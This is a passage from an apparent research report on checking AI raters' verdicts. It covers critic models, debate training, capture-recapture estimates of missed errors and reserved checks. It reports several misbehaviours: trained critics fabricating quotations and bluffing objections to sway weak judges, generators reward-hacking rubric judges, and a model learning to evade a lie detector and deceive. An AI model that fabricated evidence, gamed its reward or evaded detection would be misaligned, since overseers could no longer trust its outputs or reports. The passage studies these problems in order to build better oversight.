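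OpenAI gave an early demonstration in June 2024 with *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read a question and an answer and comment on passages of the answer. Most of the answers were short Python programs from ChatGPT's training data.

Training a critic requires people to rate critiques, but they may not be able to tell a real bug from an imaginary one. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used RLHF to train the critic on these rankings. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did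 much worse in automated tests.

In blind comparisons, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. The models also caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, but they also mention gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

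The 63% is limited evidence about approved outputs, because the naturally occurring errors were clear faults for which a rater had already marked the programs down. In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

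This is close to a reversal test with a control group, but the two groups of answers differ. The 24% comes only from answers in which the critic reported a problem, and these may have been worse than average. There was also no answer key, so the 24% may include people persuaded by a false objection.

The models invented bugs and made trivial complaints often, and much more often than people did. Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to contain both. McAleese and colleagues searched over 28 candidate critiques to adjust the balance between real and invented bugs, but they don't know which balance would be best for training.

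Contractors paired with the critic received its comments as a draft, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The pairs' reviews were about as thorough as the critic's and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than reviews people wrote alone. The study did not train a model on the improved ratings. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warn that critics could also introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

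### Training a generator and a critic against each other

If the rater is an AI judge, a developer can repeat the exchange many thousands of times and train both sides on the results. This is a form of debate, a training method in which models compete to convince a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that such training made judges more accurate, after earlier attempts had produced no significant improvement.

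Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked whether a critic can stop the main model from exploiting its judge. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, a generator solves a competition maths problem and a critic writes a short critique of the solution. A judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes accept it, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns both roles. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, never changes and has no answer key. The researchers used the key only to measure accuracy and to train one version for comparison:

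| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) = 45% of the accuracy lost by not having the key. The reported probability that the critic's version was better is 99.87%, but Kenton and colleagues caution that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. The gain of about two points also comes from pooling only three training runs without a critic and four with one, and there was a single run with the answer key.

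They consider the judge's stability more important than the higher peak. They scored the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the correct ones, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For example, a judge that accepts 90 of 100 right answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones scores 0.61. If it later accepts 60 of the wrong ones, its score falls to 0.35.

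Without a critic, the judge's score fell steadily, and the generator's accuracy declined after its peak while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that maintains accuracy is safer than one that requires the developer to stop training at the right moment.

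### How the critic exploited the judge

These results depended on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for longer ones. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless the developer restricts them. However, the limit can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error, which may take more than 150 words.

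The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Even with the limit, it did so often early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward came only from rejections. It learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, which the judge accepted, and to quibble about the wording of problems, which rarely won a majority of votes.

The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. When the researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely fabricated quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the weaker judge more reliable, nearly as accurate as the standard judge with a critic and no reply. However, the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

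### When an untrained critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics without training any model. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model from the same company judged whether each solution was correct. In one condition, the judge read only the solution and the strong model's defence of it. In the other, it also read a critic's view, and the critic could agree or disagree with the solution. The gain below is in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. "Checked" is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution for itself, as estimated from a review of transcripts:

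| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

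The last two differences could be due to chance. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and how often it rejected correct solutions changed little.

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can, and only if the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which one matters more. An expanded account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes a capability threshold below which judges don't benefit.

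Where the critic helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. A separate judge is worth having when the critic might be wrong on purpose, for example because training rewards it for every rejection, but this experiment didn't include such a critic.

### Why the experiments disagree

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used selection to imitate training. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model acting as judge scored every pair. The researchers used these scores to calculate what happens when a generator submits the best-scoring of several solutions and a critic uses the most damaging of several critiques. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's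 score alone lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference, but the results were too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

This seems to conflict with the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where training the critic was essential. In their preliminary tests, a critic that didn't learn gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. The difference may come from what the generator could learn. Selecting from ten or twenty solutions to one question can turn up one that happens to get past a fixed critic. But a generator trained on many questions can learn a habit that gets past the same critic every time, and then the critic must change too. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such habits.

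Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar design, in which the generator's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious critiques. They point out that its problems were easier. The model could already solve most of them, and the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the experimenters limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real faults to report, and rewarding it for rejections encourages it to make some up. The experiment also lacked the strict limit on critiques that Kenton and colleagues used, which may have contributed, but no experiment has tested these differences separately.

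A generator's accuracy can rise even while spurious critiques mislead the judge, because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the critiques reduce the judge's acceptance of right solutions to 20% and of wrong ones to 5%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but it is still four times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one, so training still rewards the generator for being right. A rise in the generator's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are reliable enough for evaluation.

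Another reason for mixed results is that the judge in many earlier studies lacked information the debaters had. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design in which the judge hasn't read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the debaters can show verified quotations from it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked information in this way, but gave mixed results otherwise. A quotation helps a judge who hasn't read the story even if the argument around it is poor. Raters of an essay or a program usually have the whole output in front of them, so the mixed results are a better guide to how much a critic would help them.

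### Whether a false claim is easier to expose than to defend

The case for critics rests on an asymmetry between attack and defence. A proof of 50 steps fails if one step is wrong. The defender has to make all 50 hold, while the critic has to find one bad step and the rater has to check only that one. Let J(a, c) be the probability that the judge accepts answer a after reading critique c. The critic chooses the critique that makes this as low as possible, and the generator chooses the answer that survives best:

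max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ]

If every wrong answer has a critique that defeats it and no right answer does, the generator's best strategy is to answer correctly. Elasky and colleagues found some support for the first half of this condition. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems scored 76–91% when judging solutions. But the gap between solving and judging was also large in the two pairs where the critic didn't help, so a large gap isn't enough to make a critic useful.

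Critic models can have difficulty with long arguments. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the critic has time to check 20 chosen at random. It finds the error one time in five. Otherwise, an absurd conclusion may show that there is a mistake without showing where, and a critic could just as easily claim that a sound argument has a mistake somewhere. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. A newer protocol, prover–estimator debate, aims to reduce it. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, tests that protocol with trained language models and, as its title suggests, reports failures.

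When the judge rules only on the final answer, as in Kenton and colleagues' work, finding one bad step doesn't prove the answer wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number. The judge may then have to solve the problem independently, which the critic was supposed to make unnecessary.

Critics can also share the generator's blind spots, since models tend to make the same errors. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles, and Elasky and colleagues took each judge and critic from the same company. In the latter study, critics erred mostly by failing to object to wrong solutions. Shared blind spots would explain this, but so would the difficulty of the problems. On Answer D, a critic that learned from the specialists' textbooks would probably miss the mistake it shares with them. On Answer C, a critic can flag that nothing in the product description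 supports the promise, but it has no information about how the purchase will turn out.

The second half of the condition, that no critique defeats a right answer, is also doubtful. A critic could tell the rater of Answer A that the statistic's source doesn't exist. It could also say this about a genuine statistic, and a rater who didn't look for the source might then reject a sound essay. Searching through more critiques, or training the critic for longer, finds more of these false but effective objections along with the true ones.

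Two results suggest that being right gives a critic only a limited advantage. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to classify solutions, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, critics could not reason privately and often raised several false objections before a real one, by which time the judge distrusted them.

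### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A rater can correctly reject a wrong output because of a false objection. The reversal test counts this as a success, although the rater hasn't found the fault. Suppose raters withdraw 60 of 100 wrong approvals, but the critic named the real fault in only 40 of those 60 cases. In the other 20, raters gave in to a false objection, which would have worked on a correct output too. Alongside the overall reversal rate (60% in this example), the developer should report the share of wrong approvals that raters withdrew after the critic named a real fault (40%).

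In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap can be between recognizing that a solution is flawed and identifying the flaw. They assembled long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on what was wrong in each flawed solution. Models attempted the two tasks in that order, and another model compared their explanations with the experts' notes.

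The best score for separating right from flawed solutions to medical exam questions was 0.94 out of 1, and the best model identified the real flaw in 80% of the flawed solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 0.80 and 69%. Both percentages include flawed solutions that the model had accepted, so the share of rejections with the right reason would be somewhat higher. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed science solutions but clearly worse at explaining what was wrong with them. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

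The hardest test is the closest to what a rater does when reading a critique. Models and human experts were given arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but misdescribed its errors, and had to say what was wrong with each argument. The best model succeeded in 40.1% of cases and human experts in 26.4%. Experts may describe the same fault in different ways, which would lower both figures. Even so, a bad objection seems hard to notice when its conclusion is correct.

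In training, the reason for a rejection matters less at first, because a wrong answer loses its reward whether the critic found a genuine fault or bluffed, but it affects what the critic learns. If bluffing earns the critic the same reward as finding a genuine fault, and is easier, training will favour bluffing. A developer can reduce this by asking the judge to name the faulty step and rewarding the critic only when that step fails an independent check, though such checks exist mainly for mathematics and code.

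### What remains to be shown for human raters

The experiments with trained critics used AI judges, which differ from human judges. A person may be less impressed by capital letters but may also skip the check when short of time. According to Kenton and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the first experiments with human debaters and human judges did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later experiment, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

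McAleese and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence, since their contractors often deleted the critic's comments instead of accepting everything it wrote. But the contractors could run the code and had far more time than the 3 to 10 minutes that Wen and colleagues gave their raters. McAleese and colleagues also measured the quality of reviews, which doesn't show how often a false objection makes a person withdraw a correct approval.

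An experiment could measure this directly. People would rate gold items under their usual time limit. Researchers would then return each approved item with either no objection, a genuine critique from the model, or a plausible but false objection, assigned at random. The raters would give a new verdict and say what they had checked. Estimating an R(right) of about 10% to within 3 points would take about 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9/0.03² = 384 correct approvals in each group, with one rating per item. The researchers would also have to repeat the test after training the critic against people's verdicts, because rewarding it for persuading people may teach it to mislead them.

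A further step would be to train one model on ratings made with a critic's help and another on ordinary ratings, then compare their answers to problems not used in training. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal test but say it was too expensive for their study. It would also be worth trying on essays and advice, where a rater can't settle an objection by running a program.

### What a critic costs

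A developer who only wants better labels can use one critique per output. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the later replies changed only 1–6% of verdicts in the pairs where the critic helped. Studying longer exchanges is expensive because the number of responses multiplies with each round. With 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each and 20 replies to each critique, Arcadia Alignment needed about 52,500 responses per question, at a cost of around $500.

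Training a critic alongside the generator takes more computation than training the generator alone. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and used only half of each batch to train the generator to solve problems, so the generator needed more steps to reach its peak performance. Using separate models for the two roles would double the memory required. Training on human ratings also takes people's time, and data collection for CriticGPT lasted several months.

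The largest recurring demand on human raters is reading and checking objections. If each objection takes two minutes, raters need about 33 hours for 1,000 approved outputs. In the base-rate example, that is more than five hours for each of the six errors exposed, not counting the time needed to separate those errors from the 99 mistaken reversals.

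## What each check catches, what it costs and how to combine them

The five checks use different outside standards, so each has its own blind spot and its own kind of false alarm:

| Check | Outside standard | Exploits it catches | Main blind spot | Typical false alarm | Time to a result | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing groups | Raters with other identities or beliefs | Appeals to one group's beliefs | Errors every group makes | A difference in values | Days | Recruiting rare groups |
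| Gold items | An answer key | Wrong answers that look right | Tasks without a key | A right answer the key rejects | Hours to days | Writing and testing the key |
| Later outcomes | What happened after use | False promises | Harms nobody records | Bad luck or another cause | Weeks to years | Follow-up and waiting |
| Expert adjudication | Knowledge, time and sources | Errors that take research to find | Mistakes the experts share | The expert's own taste | Days to weeks | Experts' hours |
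| Critic model | A counterargument | Specific faults the rater overlooked | Faults the critic can't see | A persuasive false objection | Minutes to days | Raters' time checking objections |

Applied to the four wrong answers, the checks should do roughly this:

| | Groups | Gold items | Outcomes | Experts | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: essay with an invented statistic | Likely, if one group doubts the figure | Only if the key covers the figure | No | Yes, if they look for the source | Yes, if the rater looks for the source |
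| B: program that fails on large inputs | Only if one group tests large inputs | Yes | Yes, once someone uses a large input | Probably | Probably |
| C: advice with a false promise | Weakly, through sceptical buyers | No | Yes | Only if the product description contradicts it | Can flag the promise as unsupported |
| D: claim built on specialists' mistake | Only with people outside the field | Only if the key avoids the mistake | Only if the mistake has visible effects | Rarely | Rarely |

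Answers A, B and C each have at least one check that should expose them, but no single check is strong on all three.

All five checks can miss Answer D, since the specialists' mistake may also be in the answer key and in the critic's training. The developer needs a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If the claim in Answer D is that an alloy keeps its strength at 600°C, a laboratory can heat a sample and measure its strength, which gives the developer an answer key. An engineer who builds a part from the alloy and watches it bend has observed an outcome. If nobody can make such a measurement and the claim has no observable consequences, all five checks may pass it.

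### Estimating the errors that two checks both miss

Comparing the results of two checks can sometimes give an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose a critic finds 40 wrong outputs in a batch and an expert working separately finds 30, including 20 that the critic also found. Together they have found 50. The critic found 20 of the expert's 30, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the wrong outputs, the batch contains 60, so both checks missed 10.

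The mathematician George Pólya proposed this estimate for proofreading in 1975, as Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, recounts. Let e be the unknown number of errors, and let two proofreaders detect each error with probabilities p and q. They find about a = pe and b = qe errors. If they work independently, they have about c = pqe errors in common, so

ab/c = (pe × qe)/(pqe) = e

Biologists call the method capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers use it to estimate how many faults remain in a document after several people have inspected it.

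Even with independent checks, the estimate in the example has a standard error of about 5, so the number of unseen errors could be anywhere from 0 to about 20. The estimate is much less stable when the two checks find few errors in common. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how research papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of these and three that the evaluator had missed. The formula gives a total of 4 × 4/1 = 16, but it would have given 8 if two of each checker's four errors had been shared instead of one. For small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1, which gives 11.5 here.

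The developer should count only confirmed errors. If 10 of the critic's 40 findings are false objections, the correct estimate is 30 × 30/20 = 45, and counting the false objections inflates it by 15.

Each check should run without access to the other's results. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) found that telling GPT-5.4 how many errors to expect when proofreading raised its score for reporting the right number from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the right errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found more of the right errors when given a number, even a false one, so the effect varies between models.

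### Why the estimate is usually too low

Two checks tend to find the same easy errors. Suppose a batch has 50 easy errors, which each check finds 80% of the time, and 50 hard errors, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each check finds 45 errors, and 32.5 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 45 × 45/32.5, or about 62, although there are 100. Together the checks find 57.5 errors on average, so a developer would expect about 5 more when more than 42 remain.

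In general, let p̄ and q̄ be the average detection probabilities, and let cov be the covariance between them across errors, which is positive when errors that are easy for one check are also easy for the other. With many errors, the estimate comes to about

e × p̄q̄ / (p̄q̄ + cov)

The extreme case is an error that neither check can detect. If the first example had another 40 errors like Answer D, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 60.

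When the checks specialise in different errors, the estimate is instead too high. Suppose there are 30 coding errors and 30 false promises. One check finds 90% of the coding errors and 10% of the false promises, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 30 errors, but they share only 5.4 on average, so the estimate is about 167 when the true total is 60. This could easily happen to a developer who compares two checks from the first table, such as later outcomes and a critic. The method works better with two checks of the same kind, such as two experts or two unrelated critics, and the result is then best read as a minimum.

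Studies of software inspection confirm that the estimate tends to be low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) used records of NASA professionals inspecting documents with 15 to 29 known defects. With two inspectors, the standard formula's median estimate was 45% too low. Other formulas with similarly stable results were 36% and 52% too low, and none was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, the paper recommends a jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

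Multiplying the estimates by a constant to correct the bias didn't solve the problem. With two inspectors, it roughly tripled the variance of the standard formula's error. It also left the worst underestimates too low and turned fairly accurate estimates into overestimates. Briand and colleagues mention an earlier method in which testers looked for planted defects, but planted defects tend to be much easier to find than real ones. A developer who used errors planted in gold items to estimate how many natural errors raters miss would have the same problem.

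An estimate of the number of defects can be too low and still lead to the right decision. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated two inspectors checking a document with 30 defects. Each inspector found easy defects 45% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Chapman's formula was typically 3% too low when all the defects were easy and 57% too low when 20 were hard. But an organisation mainly wants to know whether to inspect the document again. Suppose it requires inspectors to find at least 57% of the defects, and they have found 20 of 30. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low, but it still leads to the correct decision to stop. Across the simulations, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that using Chapman's formula led to better decisions than never inspecting again, which is what most organisations did.

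An estimate that many rating errors remain is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate is poor evidence of safety. There is also little practical experience to learn from. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, concluded that most studies had evaluated the method and that reports of its use were still needed.

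### Spending $12,000 on critics, experts or both

In this invented example, raters have approved 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, though the developer doesn't know how many. The developer has $12,000 to spend on checking them. Running a critic costs $0.30 per output, and an expert verdict, which we assume is always right, costs $30. The critic objects to 300 of the wrong outputs and 500 of the correct ones.

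| Plan | Expert verdicts | Wrong outputs found | Cost per wrong output found | Standard error of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts judge a random sample | 400 | 20 | $600 | 1.1 points |
| Critic reads everything, experts judge flagged outputs | 300 | 112 | $107 | No estimate |
| Critic reads everything, experts judge 100 flagged and 200 unflagged outputs | 300 | 42 | $287 | 1.0 points |

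The $3,000 spent on the critic would otherwise buy 100 expert verdicts. Even so, having experts judge only flagged outputs finds more errors than having them judge random ones, as long as flagged outputs are more than 4/3 times as likely to be wrong. Here they are 7.5 times as likely (37.5% compared with 5%). A developer could also skip the experts and discard everything the critic flags. That costs only $3,000 and removes 300 wrong outputs, but also 500 sound ones.

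With the two samples weighted by group size, as before, the mixed plan's estimate of the overall error rate is

0.08 × 37.5% + 0.92 × 2.2% = 5%

Its standard error is

√(0.08² × 0.375 × 0.625/100 + 0.92² × 0.022 × 0.978/200) = 0.010

This is slightly more precise than the random sample of 400, although it uses 100 fewer expert verdicts. The flagged group is small, so uncertainty about it hardly affects the total, and nearly all the unflagged outputs are right, so the expert verdicts on them vary little. A critic whose objections were unrelated to the real errors would not give this benefit, and the developer would have wasted the $3,000.

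### Why targeted checking needs a random sample

Targeted checking finds the most errors but doesn't show how many are left. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the outputs that nobody reviews:

Remaining error rate = π × (1 − R)/(1 − b)

Here π is the original error rate, R is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and b is the share of outputs they review. Under the plan to judge 300 flagged outputs, R is 112/500, or about 22%, and b is 3%, so finding 112 errors lowers the error rate by only one percentage point, to 4.0%. If the developer also discards the 500 flagged outputs that the experts had no time to judge, the rate falls to about 2%, but this also throws away about 312 sound outputs.

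The developer needs to know π to use this formula. Expert verdicts on flagged outputs aren't enough to determine it, because they don't cover errors the critic missed. In the mixed plan, the random sample of unflagged outputs provides an estimate of how common those errors are.

Random samples also show whether a new version of the system is better. Suppose a retrained version still gets 500 of 10,000 approved outputs wrong, but the critic now flags only 100 of them. If the critic still flags 500 sound outputs, one flagged output in six is wrong, and experts who judge 300 flagged outputs find about 50 errors, down from 112. The developer may conclude that the system has improved, although only the critic's performance has changed. Random samples of both versions would tend to show an error rate of about 5%. With 400 outputs per version, the difference between the two error rates has a standard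 error of 1.5 points, so the developer would need larger samples to detect a small change.

### When a check becomes a training reward

Training could cause this decline in the critic's performance. A system rewarded for passing a check can learn to exploit the check's blind spots, as it can with a rater's, and its score on that check then becomes poor evidence of quality.

An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, illustrates the difference between using a test to select and letting people prepare for it. If Bob looks for a French speaker by asking for a translation, the first person to succeed probably speaks French. If he instead puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to anyone who can say "I want a million pounds" in French, people who don't speak French will look the phrase up. The post also explains that selecting with a weak test helps little.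 If 1% of models are aligned (have the goals their developers intended) and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes still has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

If a developer trains ten versions and keeps the one that scores best on a reserved check, that score will also tend to be too high, for the same reason as in best-of-K selection. But choosing among ten finished versions gives far fewer chances to exploit the check than training against it for thousands of steps.

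Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a reserved check in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics but never supplied the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how much of the training judge's newly given credit all three panel members rejected.

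With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, supported the panel's scores, as the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

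The panel also missed faults that the rubrics left out, because it used the same rubrics as the training judge. Even with the stronger training judge, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without rubrics preferred the original one. Completeness had improved, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. A reserved check should therefore use a different method from the training reward, as well as a different judge. Setting aside some gold items has the same weakness if every item tests only the final answer.

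*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar comparison as a warning signal. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers. The researchers track whether the gap between the scores widens, rather than how large it is, because a fixed bias in either judge only shifts its scores by a constant. The gap won't widen if the model learns an exploit that raises both judges' scores equally.

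Some flawed rewards do little damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checks and concludes that the damage depends most on whether the model can learn to trigger an error. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered final accuracy on a maths test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the check wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. In a third, incomplete software tests inflated the training score by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate problems hardly changed. A developer needs results on separate problems to tell these outcomes apart.

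Good checks can also be worth training on, because a check that only measures errors doesn't reduce them. The hindsight ratings of Liang and colleagues and the critic of Kenton and colleagues improved results because they were part of training. A reply to the post about Bob, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some checks are more useful in training and others are more useful kept out of it, and that the checks a developer leaves out determine what they can still measure.

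In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label training examples. In some settings, the model learned to evade the detector and deceived in over 85% of cases. But it learned to be honest if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

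A developer can train on the checks that are hardest to exploit, such as answer keys and recorded outcomes, along with one critic. For measurement, the developer can reserve a different critic, gold items of a different design, and expert verdicts on a random sample. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until scores on the reserved checks improve, those checks gradually become training rewards too, so some need replacing from time to time.

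### Which checks to combine for each type of task

For short factual answers, most of the money should go to gold items, because keys are cheap to write and give quick results. Automatic marking tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. A person or a second model should therefore review a sample of the rejections before the developer blames the raters for approving them. For questions without a key, experts with access to sources should check a small random sample. Comparing groups is worth its cost mainly where people have a stake in the answer, as with the statistic in Answer A.

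A critic is most useful for long technical work, such as programs and proofs, because the rater can often settle an objection by running the program or checking the step. Automatic tests are also useful, but they tend to accept wrong work. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Language models can write more tests, but 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the correct repair. A sensible combination is a critic for every output, experts for random samples of flagged and unflagged work, and a record of which programs later needed fixing. Claims that nobody can check by running a program, like those in Answer D, need a measurement or at least a reviewer from another field.

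To check advice, the developer needs to measure later outcomes for users randomly assigned to different versions of the system. Until then, the developer can use a critic to flag unsupported promises and gold items to test the facts within the advice. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, experts should review risky advice before anyone follows it. They should also judge a random sample of the advice, because serious harms may be too rare to show up in the outcomes.

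For value-laden writing, the developer should first separate the factual claims from the judgments. Gold items or experts with access to sources can test the claims, and a critic can suggest which ones to look up. Groups with different views can then rate the corrected text, and the developer can report any remaining gap between their ratings as a disagreement instead of training it away. Some raters should also judge the piece as a whole without a checklist, because Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics missed a decline in relevance and conciseness. Later outcomes help little here, as with Answer A.
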